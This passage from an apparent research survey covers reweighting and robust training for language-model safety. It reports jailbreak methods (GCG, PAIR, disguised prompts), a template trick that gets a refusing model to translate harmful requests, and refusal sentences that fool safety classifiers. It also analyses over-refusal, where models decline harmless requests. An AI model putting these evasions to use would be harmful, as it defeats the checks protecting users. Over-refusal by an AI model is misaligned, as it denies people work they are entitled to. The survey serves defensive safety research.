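*Not Safe for All* examined text filters that decide whether an image generator should accept a prompt, and found that existing filters treat the same request differently depending on its dialect. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. Random typos that altered the prompts by a similar amount changed its false-alarm rate by less than half a point, so the filter was reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar text. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful prompts when they were in dialect, catching 30.0% in standard English and 25.4% in Jamaican English.

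The study then trained a small classifier of the same design as the open-source filter (DistilBERT) on prompts in standard English and five other varieties. Six varieties and two labels, harmful and harmless, make 12 groups. The training set stayed the same size while the share of standard English varied, and each setting ran with ten random seeds. The study compared three methods:

- Average-loss training on random batches.
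- Average-loss training on balanced batches, which contain on average the same number of examples from each group.
- Group DRO, which uses the same balanced batches and also gives more weight to the worst group.

The study's version of group DRO changes both the batches and the objective, so balanced batches with an average loss are a useful comparison.

| Standard English in training | Method | Mean accuracy | Worst-group accuracy (± standard deviation) | Gap in false alarms between dialects and standard English |
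|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.0% | Average loss | 99.95% | 99.54% ± 0.99 | 0.12 points |
| 99.0% | Balanced batches | 99.92% | 99.65% ± 0.37 | 0.06 points |
| 99.0% | Group DRO | 99.99% | 99.92% ± 0.17 | 0.02 points |
| 99.5% | Average loss | 97.72% | 84.58% ± 19.71 | 5.24 points |
| 99.5% | Balanced batches | 98.70% | 90.79% ± 16.61 | 3.00 points |
| 99.5% | Group DRO | 98.73% | 91.50% ± 17.23 | 2.93 points |
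| 100% | Average loss | 95.04% | 68.17% ± 17.30 | 11.47 points |

At 99.5% standard English, balanced batches raised worst-group accuracy by 6.2 points, and the worst-group objective added another 0.7. The standard deviations are large because the classifier collapsed in only some runs. With ten runs, each mean has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, so the extra 0.7 points could easily be noise, and even the 6.2-point gain is uncertain.

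Doubling the amount of dialect data helped more than any choice of weights. The training set had about 4,150 prompts, so 0.5% of it is about 20 dialect prompts, or two for each of the ten dialect groups. With about 40, every method, including ordinary average-loss training, reached at least 99.5% on the worst group.

With no dialect prompts, mean accuracy was still 95.04%, but worst-group accuracy was 68.17%. Group DRO was impossible in this setting because the dialect groups had no examples to weight.

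This result suggests that gains credited to group DRO in chat models may also come from balanced batches. Idrissi and colleagues found something similar on other classification tasks, where equal sampling came within about two points of group DRO. But filtering these prompts is much easier than resisting jailbreaks. The harmful prompts came from a benchmark of risky image requests and the harmless ones from captions of everyday photographs, so the classifier could mostly tell them apart by subject. A language model produced the dialect versions by translation, and nobody chose them to defeat the filter.

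The retrained classifier's failures were also almost all false alarms on harmless dialect prompts. Its detection of harmful prompts differed by at most 0.07 points between standard English and the other varieties. The experiment is therefore evidence about over-refusal, and reweighting had almost no missed harmful prompts to fix. The results may also not carry over from a classifier to a chat model, which has to write a whole reply instead of giving a single score.

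### Reweighting what the model writes

Reweighting can also apply to a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores each output, and training raises the average score. A few very bad outputs can disappear in that average. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, replace the average with CVaR, so that training concentrates on the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outputs:

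1. Draw a batch of prompts and let the current model complete each one.
2. Score the completions with the reward model.
3. Update the model using only the completions with the lowest scores.

Training starts with the whole batch and gradually drops the better completions. With a batch of 100 and $\alpha = 0.2$, it would go from using all 100 to using the worst 20. The gradual change matters because the model must also train on successful completions to learn what a good one looks like.

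Chaudhary and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older models without refusal training. One task was to finish a film review positively, however negative its opening. On the most negative openings, GPT-2's mean sentiment score was −2.61 before training, −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after CVaR training. Standard deviations over three seeds were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for CVaR. GPT-J's score improved from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run. CVaR training also beat RLHF on two tasks where the model had to continue toxic text without toxicity. However, it gave a slightly worse fit to ordinary positive reviews, and the fit got worse as $\alpha$ got smaller.

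A developer has to choose $\alpha$ before training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by training one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input. A small network turns the chosen $\alpha$ into a mixture of five sets of adjustments to the model's attention parameters. This adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

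Chaudhary and colleagues rank all the completions in a batch together, so the worst fraction comes mostly from the hardest prompts. Liu and colleagues define the worst fraction separately for each prompt, so it also includes an occasional bad reply to an easy prompt.

The table gives results for Pythia-70M, a very small model. The safety scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, and the review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment. Higher is better for both.

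| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR with $\alpha = 0.9$ | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| CVaR with $\alpha = 0.1$ | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| One model with adjustable $\alpha$ | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% gave better scores than training on the worst 90%, even when the measure covered 80% of replies. So focusing on bad outputs doesn't have to make typical outputs worse. It seemed to make them worse on the reviews, although the standard deviations there were about 0.25.

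The main experiments in both papers use difficult prompts, not jailbreaks. They show that CVaR can improve a model's worst outputs on prompts like those in training. Defending against an attacker who can choose the prompt is a different problem, because the model writes new replies during training but the prompts stay fixed.

### Bad replies that the model almost never writes

Selecting the worst replies from a batch helps only if the batch contains bad ones. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, a batch of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing one. In the other 95% of batches, CVaR would concentrate on the worst of 500 acceptable replies.

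Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, deal with this by searching for bad replies. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample replies $y$ to a prompt $x$ from

$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the current model, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ controls how strongly the distribution favours low rewards. This is the KL-DRO weighting with the negative reward as the loss and $1/\beta$ as the temperature. Suppose a harmful reply has probability 0.0001 and reward −7, and all other replies have reward 3. With $\beta = 1$, the harmful reply's share rises from 0.01% to about 69%.

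The limits of the training data matter less here, because a language model gives every possible reply at least a tiny probability. The worst case can therefore include replies nobody has seen, but only to prompts on the training list.

The difficulty is drawing samples from $\sigma_\theta$. RePULSe does it in four steps:

1. Train a second language model, the sampler, to write replies that get low rewards but that the main model might still produce.
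2. Draw replies from the sampler, and weight each by the ratio of its probability under $\sigma_\theta$ to its probability under the sampler.
3. Update the main model to make these replies less likely.
4. In the same update, apply ordinary reinforcement learning to the main model's own replies, which maintains the average reward.

Zhao and colleagues first tried RePULSe on one prompt with replies of at most two tokens, short enough to calculate the total probability of swear words directly. Standard reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first but then barely further. RePULSe kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

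They then trained two small chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. Comparing RePULSe with a version that has no sampler separates reweighting from search. This version reweighted the main model's own replies towards the same target $\sigma_\theta$. At low rates of bad replies, RePULSe achieved a better trade-off between average reward and bad replies. It did so with half as many updates to the main model, because all the methods had the same sampling budget and RePULSe used half of it on the sampler.

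Zhao and colleagues also ran a small attack test. For each of ten held-out prompts, GCG searched for a ten-token suffix for 250 steps, and the model then wrote 1,000 replies. The attack counted as successful if any reply scored below a reward threshold. RePULSe appeared to reduce the attack success rate, and on the larger model the reduction came with a stronger penalty on bad replies. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks because, with only ten prompts, each one changes the success rate in a single run by 10 percentage points. Low reward is also only a proxy for harm.

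RePULSe's sampler resembles an attacker, but it is given the prompts and searches only for bad replies to them. Red teaming searches for prompts that produce bad replies, and Zhao and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary.

### Robust training on preferences

Other work applies DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise the DPO loss of the worst group. (Their abbreviation, GRPO, is also the name of a different reinforcement learning method.) When they trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, accuracy improved for the country with the worst results.

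Synthetic experiments by Ramesh and colleagues support the idea that balancing corrects for a group's rarity and group DRO for its difficulty. When two groups were the same size but one was harder to learn, weighting by group size changed nothing, while their group-robust method reduced the worst group's loss. They say the method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally hard.

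They suggest using harmful and harmless prompts as groups, but their main experiments don't test this grouping or include any jailbreaks. In the main example for their KL and Wasserstein versions of DPO, Xu and colleagues train on preferences generated with one reward model and evaluate on different objectives. Robustness to a new set of preferences is useful, but it doesn't imply that a model will recognise a disguised harmful request.

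### Putting harmless requests in the same disguises

The strongest jailbreak results without an attacker in training come from adding examples. A common approach is to rewrite harmful requests in forms such as role-play and translation exercises, then train the model to refuse them. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* that if only harmful requests appear in these forms, the model can learn to refuse the form itself. It would then refuse harmless role-play and might still answer a harmful request in a form it hadn't seen.

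The WIFA method puts harmful and harmless requests into the same seven forms. The training set has 250 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, each in all seven forms. Each harmful request also appears in two direct versions, which brings the total to 5,750 examples. For a disguised request, the model learns to restate the plain request and then give the reply it originally gave to that plain request. WIFA needs neither an attacker nor a stronger teacher model, but someone had to choose the seven forms.

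Wu and colleagues built two training methods on this data. WIFA-Boost puts safety first. It trains on all the examples, and then trains again on the harmful ones together with the 500 harmless requests in plain form. The other method, A-GCRT, tries to limit over-refusal by making the model treat every form of a request alike. It computes a score $s_i$ for each form $i$ at the point where the reply begins, with positive scores leaning towards refusal and negative ones towards answering. For $K$ forms of one request with mean score $\bar{s}$, it adds two penalties to the usual loss:

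$$L_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(s_i - \bar{s})^2, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\, m - \bar{s}) & \text{if the request is harmful}\\ \max(0,\, m + \bar{s}) & \text{if it is harmless}\end{cases}$$

The variance penalty is zero when all forms get the same score. The anchor penalty pushes the mean score towards refusal for harmful requests and towards answering for harmless ones, until the mean passes a margin $m$.

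Suppose three forms of a harmful request score 8, 6 and −2, so the model leans towards answering the third. The mean is 4, close to a margin of 5, so the anchor penalty is only 1. But the variance penalty is 18.7, so training still acts on the one bad prompt, whereas group DRO could miss it.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Like XSTest, OR-Bench measures over-refusal. The version used here consists of harmless requests that are especially likely to trigger a refusal.

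| Measure | Original model | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, 15 attack families not in training (mean of three models) | 47.2% | 9.7% | 12.4% |
| ASR, GCG (mean of three models) | 47.1% | 8.9% | 21.8% |
| ASR, random search for a prompt (mean of three models) | 49.6% | 12.7% | 21.3% |
| OR-Bench requests refused, Qwen | 25.7% | 56.0% | 17.4% |
| OR-Bench requests refused, Llama | 30.9% | 64.3% | 38.9% |
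| Harmless XSTest requests refused, Qwen | 10.7% | 20.9% | 16.3% |

Both training methods lowered the attack success rate for every model and every type of attack. GCG and the random search optimised their prompts separately against each trained model, so the low rates reflect more than resistance to stored attacks. A fixed training set can therefore protect against attacks it doesn't contain, at least when its examples vary the form of a request while keeping its intent.

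WIFA-Boost roughly doubled over-refusal on OR-Bench for Qwen and Llama. A-GCRT reduced it on Qwen but not on Llama or Mistral, and Qwen refused more of the harmless XSTest requests after A-GCRT than before. The result on Qwen also depends on the margin, which Wu and colleagues set to $m = 5$. With $m = 2.5$, Qwen refused 29.3% of OR-Bench requests, and with $m = 10$ and the same weight on the anchor penalty it refused 61.3%.

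Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the data to see what made the difference. The middle column of the next table shows the share of harmful requests that Qwen refused on SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark, averaged over five kinds of rewording. The original model refused 22.1%.

| Training data for Qwen | Harmful requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests only | 38.7% | 65.6% |
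| Plain harmless requests added | 40.8% | 72.7% |
| Harmless requests added in the seven forms | 43.6% | 76.0% |
| Plain harmless requests, with the model restating requests | 47.5% | 52.9% |
| Harmless requests in the seven forms, with restating | 63.6% | 69.7% |

These results support the method more than the explanation. Over-refusal rose from 72.7% to 76.0% when the harmless requests appeared in the same forms as the harmful ones. It should have fallen if sharing the forms were enough to stop the model from refusing requests because of their form. The large safety gain came only when the model also restated the request.

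Two further experiments come close to reweighting, because they mostly change how much each kind of example counts. In one, Wu and colleagues kept the harmful examples fixed and varied the number of harmless ones. Qwen refused 47.1% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests with half as many harmless examples as harmful ones, 63.6% with 1.56 times as many, and 48.0% with twice as many. In the other, they changed the order of WIFA-Boost's two stages. The refusal rate was 63.7% with the normal order, 54.0% with a single run on all the examples, and 22.2% with the reverse order, which was almost the same as with no training. The balance and order of fixed data can therefore matter a great deal, but these results don't suggest that giving harmful examples more weight is always safer.

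Wu and colleagues compared WIFA with six methods that change the prompt or fine-tune on other fixed data, but not with group DRO or attacker-in-the-loop training. The results therefore do not show how much an attacker would have added, or whether reweighting the same 5,750 examples would improve them further.

### Templates in many languages

Neuwinger and colleagues, whose measurements showed how much refusal rates vary between languages, also built training data to close the gap. They faced a practical problem: a well-aligned language model often refuses to translate harmful requests. Templates get around it:

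1. A model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled slots.
2. It translates the template, which is now harmless.
3. It fills the slots with harmful terms, with names from the local culture, or with harmless terms.
4. Other models check the results.

Harmful and harmless versions then have nearly the same wording, so a model can't tell them apart by phrasing alone. The training data grew from 2,000 English requests to a large set in 44 languages. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned models on this set for one epoch and then applied DPO to pairs of the fine-tuned model's own answers.

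The table compares each instruction-tuned model before and after both stages. The ASR and the matched harmless requests come from the HarmBench part of the test set, which covers 60 languages.

| Model | ASR | Matched harmless requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused | Accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 82.6% → 34.6% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
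| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 6.0% | 83.2% → 38.4% | 80.2% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 52.5% → 49.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 4.6% → 24.8% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

The attack success rate fell for every model, and it fell almost as much in languages that were not in the training data as in those that were. Over-refusal also fell for the two Apertus models. DPO was important for reducing over-refusal. Llama refused 14.1% of the matched harmless requests after fine-tuning alone, but only 5.3% after DPO. The mathematics scores fell by 7 to 16 points, which Neuwinger and colleagues think may be due to the quality of the general instruction data they mixed in.

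The matched requests come from the same kind of templates as the training data, so they may understate over-refusal elsewhere. Llama's refusal rate barely changed on the matched requests but rose by 20 points on OR-Bench. Some of those extra refusals may be correct, since the judge model classified about 20% of the OR-Bench requests as harmful.

Filling templates with local names also revealed failures that translation alone would miss. In otherwise identical requests, local and generic terms produced harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the behaviours that failed with either kind of term failed with both. Reweighting a dataset of only translated requests would therefore not add examples of the failures specific to local names.

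Good results on translated requests don't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Before this training, Apertus-v1.5-8B gave harmful answers to about 2% of translated requests, but to 24.6% when Neuwinger and colleagues put localised requests inside known jailbreak prompts. Their main comparison of models before and after training excludes these jailbreak prompts, so it doesn't show how much the templates help against them.

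### When a combination is missing from the data

WIFA and the templates both add harmless requests that look like attacks, a combination that ordinary safety data lacks. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found another combination missing from the training data of safety classifiers, which take a prompt and a model's reply and label the reply as harmful or harmless.

Developers often build such data by using safety-trained models to write the harmless replies and models without safety training to write the harmful ones. Harmless replies to harmful prompts are then mostly refusals, and harmful replies almost never contain one. Of the 21,286 replies to harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled unharmful. But a reply can contain a refusal and still give harmful information, and training on this data doesn't teach a classifier that.

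Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the beginning of 282 harmful replies, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences on each reply and counted the replies for which at least one changed a classifier's verdict from harmful to unharmful. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that were not refusals.

| Classifier | Training data | Changed by a refusal sentence | Changed by a control sentence |
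|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard-7B originally caught only 67.4% of the harmful replies, so a refusal sentence could hide more than half of those it caught.

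Reweighting WildGuardMix couldn't correct this. A developer could sort the replies into four groups, by whether they refuse and whether they are harmful, but the group of harmful refusals would be empty. Treating every refusal to a harmful prompt as unharmful causes no errors on the training data, so no example has a high loss that would reveal the problem.

GR-Train, the other dataset that Feng and colleagues examined, has a few counterexamples that group DRO could upweight. Of its 43,074 replies to harmful prompts, 19,750 are refusals, and 114 of those are labelled harmful. If the four groups had equal weight, each of the 114 examples would count about 94 times as much as in ordinary training. That might weaken the shortcut, but a large classifier could also memorise 114 examples, and any labelling errors among them would get the same extra weight. Feng and colleagues did not try reweighting.

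Aegis2 instead adds 5,200 synthetic safe replies. Some refuse directly, while others explain the possible harm, offer different help or change the subject. Plain refusals therefore make up a smaller share of the safe replies. The two classifiers trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it were hardly more sensitive to refusal sentences than to control sentences. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because these classifiers differ from the others in more than their training data.

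Feng and colleagues also repaired existing classifiers without retraining them, by finding and suppressing the small set of internal components that respond to refusal sentences. Across seven classifiers, this cut the average share of changed verdicts from 16.4% to 3.4%. It also worked when the refusal sentence came in the middle or at the end of a reply, even though they had used only replies that began with one to find the components.

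## What happens when reweighting is added to adversarial training?

In a single training loop, an attacker can find new versions of harmful prompts while reweighting sets how much each version counts. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN (Worst-case Adversarial Reweighting via f-DivergENces), adds this reweighting to the adversarial training methods CAT, CAPO and MixAT. It lowered the attack success rate (ASR) in most of their comparisons, but in some the model also began refusing many harmless requests.

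### How WARDEN weights attacked prompts

WARDEN keeps the base method's attack, data and optimiser, and replaces only the equal weights on attacked prompts. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of harmful prompts and run the base method's attack on each.
2. Compute the loss $L_i$ on each attacked prompt.
3. Give prompt $i$ a weight proportional to $e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}$.
4. Update the model on the weighted losses. If the base method also trains on harmless conversations, add their loss as usual, without reweighting it.

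For a batch of $B$ attacked prompts, the adversarial part of the objective is

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\right\}$$

This is the KL-DRO formula with radius $\varepsilon$ and one extra constant, the soft penalty $\kappa$, which penalizes divergence even within the radius. The dual variable $\lambda$ is the multiplier that keeps the weights within the radius, and $\lambda+\kappa$ is the temperature.

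For the four attack families with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the best temperature at a radius of 0.1 is about 1.84, which raises the fourth family's weight from 25% to 46%. With $\kappa = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is then 1.74. If training shrinks every loss to a tenth, the best temperature also falls to a tenth, and the fourth family keeps its 46%. If the losses shrink to a hundredth of their original size, the best temperature would be 0.018, but the temperature can't fall below $\kappa$, so the fourth family's weight drops to 28%. The soft penalty therefore gradually switches off the reweighting once the losses are tiny, and also prevents division by zero.

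Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of setting $\lambda$:

- Fixed: $\lambda$ stays at a chosen value. The radius then has no effect on the model, because $\lambda\varepsilon$ is a constant.
- Learned: $\lambda$ starts at 5 and changes by small gradient steps alongside the model. It falls when the weights use less divergence than the radius allows, and rises when they use more.
- Solved: at every step, a bisection search (repeatedly halving an interval that contains the answer) finds the best $\lambda$ for the current batch.

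The search uses only the list of losses, so it adds almost no computation to the attack, but it finds the worst case within just one batch at a time. Zhang and colleagues kept the settings of Xhonneux and colleagues, in which a CAPO batch has 64 harmful prompts and a CAT batch has eight harmful prompts and 56 harmless examples. At a radius of 0.1, reweighting can raise one hard prompt's share of the weight from 1.6% to about 10% among 64 harmful prompts, or from 12.5% to about 29% among eight.

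### Lower attack success, mostly where the baseline was weak

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 HarmBench requests. They tried the requests directly and with human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG, then averaged the four success rates. To measure over-refusal, they used 40 simple, harmless requests from Xhonneux and colleagues, such as how to bake a chocolate cake, which were phrased as commands, like HarmBench's.

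| Base method and model | Mean ASR, equal weights | Mean ASR, $\lambda$ learned | Mean ASR, $\lambda$ solved | Harmless requests answered (equal / learned / solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Mistral-7B | 44.12% | 38.63% | 20.63% | 97.5% / 95% / 95% |
| CAPO, Zephyr-7B | 22.62% | 19.75% | 12.13% | 97.5% / 55% / 47.5% |
| CAPO, Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0.25% | 0.13% | 85% / 97.5% / 97.5% |
| CAT, Mistral-7B | 10.00% | 5.62% | 5.75% | 100% / 95% / 95% |
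| CAT, Zephyr-7B | 7.50% | 3.88% | 6.25% | 90% / 100% / 97.5% |
| CAT, Llama-2-7B | 10.63% | 7.75% | 6.50% | 97.5% / 97.5% / 97.5% |
| CAT, Llama-3-8B | 6.25% | 0% | 4.50% | 100% / 65% / 100% |
| MixAT, Zephyr-7B | 1.25% | 0% | not tested | 97.5% / 100% / – |
| MixAT, Llama-3-8B | 3.13% | 1.25% | not tested | 90% / 100% / – |

The largest gain came with CAPO on Mistral-7B, where the baseline was poor. After ordinary CAPO training, the model still answered 67.5% of undisguised harmful requests. WARDEN with a solved $\lambda$ cut that to 32.5% and GCG's success rate from 55% to 27.5%. Xhonneux and colleagues list full CAPO settings only for Gemma and Phi-3-mini, so this baseline may not have been well tuned for Mistral.

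Choosing a better base method helped more than reweighting a weak one. On Mistral-7B, CAT with equal weights had a mean ASR of 10.00%, about half that of CAPO with WARDEN. On Zephyr-7B, it also had a lower ASR (7.50% against 12.13%) and answered 90% of the harmless requests, compared with 47.5% for CAPO with WARDEN. MixAT, which widens the attacker's search to paraphrases, reached an ASR of 1.25% without reweighting.

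WARDEN's gains over CAT range from 1.25 to 6.25 points, which are hard to distinguish from variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, but they tested two copies of CAT on Llama-3-8B, the released model and one they trained themselves, which had mean ASRs of 1.25% and 6.25%. WARDEN also had a tuning advantage, since they chose its radius (from 0.05 to 0.8) and soft penalty separately for each model, though they say they used validation data and not the test requests. Still, WARDEN lowered the mean ASR in all eight comparisons with their own CAT baselines, so the improvement is probably real, even if its size is uncertain.

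The tests also leave out PAIR, the attack CAT was weakest against. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 77.5% of requests against Mistral-7B trained with CAT, while GCG succeeded on 17.5%. It is therefore unknown whether WARDEN improves robustness to PAIR.

### How much of the gain is extra refusal?

A model that refuses more of everything will also refuse more attacks. With CAPO on Zephyr-7B, WARDEN with a solved $\lambda$ cut the share of harmless requests answered from 97.5% to 47.5%, a drop of about 51%. If the share of harmful requests answered had fallen by the same proportion, without the model getting any better at telling the two apart, the ASR would have gone from 22.6% to roughly 11.0%, close to the measured 12.1%.

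| Base method and model | Treatment of $\lambda$ | ASR before | ASR expected from extra refusal alone | ASR measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPO, Zephyr-7B | Solved | 22.6% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| CAPO, Zephyr-7B | Learned | 22.6% | 12.8% | 19.8% |
| CAT, Llama-3-8B | Learned | 6.3% | 4.1% | 0% |
| CAPO, Mistral-7B | Solved | 44.1% | 43.0% | 20.6% |

Extra refusal could therefore account for all of the gain on Zephyr-7B, about a third of the gain on Llama-3-8B, and hardly any of the gain on Mistral-7B, which refused only one more harmless request than before. The calculation probably understates the effect, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will usually refuse them more readily than harmless ones.

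Zhang and colleagues describe Llama-3-8B as the main case of over-refusal, although the drop on Zephyr-7B was larger. CAPO may be especially prone to over-refusal because it trains on no harmless conversations. But CAT trains on seven harmless conversations for every harmful prompt, and its learned version on Llama-3-8B still refused 14 of the 40 harmless requests.

The Mistral result is the best evidence that reweighting can add real robustness, but Zhang and colleagues tested for over-refusal with only forty plain, harmless requests, which are very easy. The released CAT version of Zephyr-7B answered 97.5% of them. In *MixAT*'s evaluation, CAT on the same model answered only 50% of the harmless requests in XSTest, many of which look dangerous. *CHASE* trains against a learned attacker without reweighting, and the harmless requests its model refuses mostly involve fiction, role-play or games,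 the framings that jailbreaks use most. Forty plain requests would show little of this over-refusal. General knowledge tests are no substitute, because researchers usually run them without the chat format, where a model may refuse far less, as Xhonneux and colleagues point out.

### Hard prompts and harmless lookalikes

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, did test on harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Their method has no attacker in the loop. It selects the hardest prompts from a fixed set, which is a crude form of reweighting where each prompt counts fully or not at all:

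1. Take 5,000 disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and sample 64 replies to each from the current model.
2. Score each prompt by the share of its replies that at least two of three judges label harmful.
3. Keep the prompts that sometimes but not always get a harmful reply, and pair each with one of the model's own safe replies.
4. Fine-tune on the hardest half of these prompts, or on a random half for comparison.

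On Llama-3-8B, 2,607 of the 5,000 prompts never got a harmful reply, so the model could not learn from them. The method also had to drop the five hardest prompts, because every reply to them was harmful, leaving no safe one to train on.

The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts. In the mixed versions, harmful training prompts alternate with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

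| Training for Llama-3-8B | ASR | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% |
| Random half, mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% |
| Hardest half, mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% |

In the mixed versions, choosing the hardest prompts instead of random ones lowered the ASR by 2.8 points but raised refusals of harmless lookalikes by 19 points. The same calculation as before gives an expected ASR of 5.8% from the extra refusals alone, close to the measured 5.1%. On Llama-3.2-3B, the ASR fell from 6.8% to 3.4%, compared with an expected 4.8%. So most of the benefit of hard prompts may come from a general reluctance to answer anything that looks like a jailbreak.

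This result doesn't establish whether WARDEN has the same drawback, since its prompts come from a live attack, but Zhang and colleagues' test on harmless prompts could easily miss such a drawback. On plainly worded harmless prompts, the model trained on the hardest half refused slightly less often than the one trained on the random half (14.3% against 16.7%).

### The weights need careful control

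Zhang and colleagues ran CAPO on Mistral-7B with different radii and different treatments of $\lambda$. As the radius grew, the ASR fell until the radius reached about 0.1 and then rose, while general performance changed little. They suggest that a large radius puts too much weight on a few high-loss prompts. The same thing happened to CVaR on the bird photographs, where the upweighted set kept changing.

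The treatment of $\lambda$ made a larger difference:

| Weights on the attacked prompts | Mean ASR |
|---|---|
| Equal | 44.12% |
| $\lambda$ fixed at 5 | 53.6% |
| $\lambda$ learned, starting from 5 | 36.9% |
| $\lambda$ solved at each step | 20.6% |

Reweighting with a fixed $\lambda$ gave an ASR of 53.6%, which is worse than the roughly 44% without reweighting. Setting $\lambda$ too high would not explain this, because the weights would then be nearly equal and the ASR would stay near 44%. The cause may be that the scale of CAPO's loss changes a lot during training. With $\beta = 0.25$, the loss is $(h-2)^2$, where $h$ measures how far the model has shifted towards refusal, so it falls from 100 at $h = -8$ to 1 at $h = 1$. At a temperature of about 5, nearly all the weight would go to one or two prompts when losses are in the hundreds, and the weights would be almost equal when losses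 are around 1. Solving for $\lambda$ at each step avoids both problems because the temperature follows the losses.

The squared loss is also 100 at $h = 12$, when the model has moved much further towards refusal than the target. WARDEN would upweight such a prompt as if the attack had succeeded, although the update would then pull the model back towards the target.

The gap between the fixed and learned versions is harder to explain. For CAPO on Mistral-7B, the learning rate for $\lambda$ was 0.001 and the radius was 0.1. If training lasted about 360 steps, as in Xhonneux and colleagues' CAPO runs, the published update rule could lower $\lambda$ by at most 0.04 or raise it by about 1.5. That seems a small change to explain a difference of almost 17 points in ASR. Some of the difference may be due to chance. If so, the solved version's 24-point advantage over equal weights is also less certain.

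### Image classifiers gave an early warning

Researchers tried the same combination on image classifiers several years earlier. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) gave more weight to images that were easier to attack, measured by how many steps PGD needed to make the classifier fail. PGD is an attack that follows the gradient to find small changes to the pixels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy under PGD was 53.8%, compared with 46.7% for ordinary adversarial training.

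Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, then multiplied the classifier's output scores by 10 while computing the attack. This doesn't change which class has the highest score, but it gives the attack a stronger gradient. The reweighted model's accuracy under attack fell to 43.9%, below the 46.7% that ordinary adversarial training had achieved against plain PGD. The same scaling weakened attacks on the ordinary model. Reweighting had partly hidden the gradient from the attack instead of removing the weakness.

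Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023) replaced the hand-designed weights with KL-DRO weights in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, which makes their method a close forerunner of WARDEN. They wanted to protect the weakest classes in particular. Ordinary adversarial training can reach 49% accuracy under attack across CIFAR-10 but only 14% on the worst class, so an attacker who chooses the class will succeed much more often than average.

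| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Equal weights | KL-DRO weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 82.1% | 82.9% |
| PGD, all classes | 49.3% | 57.7% |
| PGD, weakest 30% of classes | 28.4% | 40.1% |
| AutoAttack, all classes | 45.2% | 45.6% |

Accuracy rose by 8.4 points against PGD, the attack used in training, but by only 0.4 points against AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. The gains against AutoAttack were larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where two versions of the method improved by 2 to 3 points. Sow and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for the weakest classes, which reweighting should help most.

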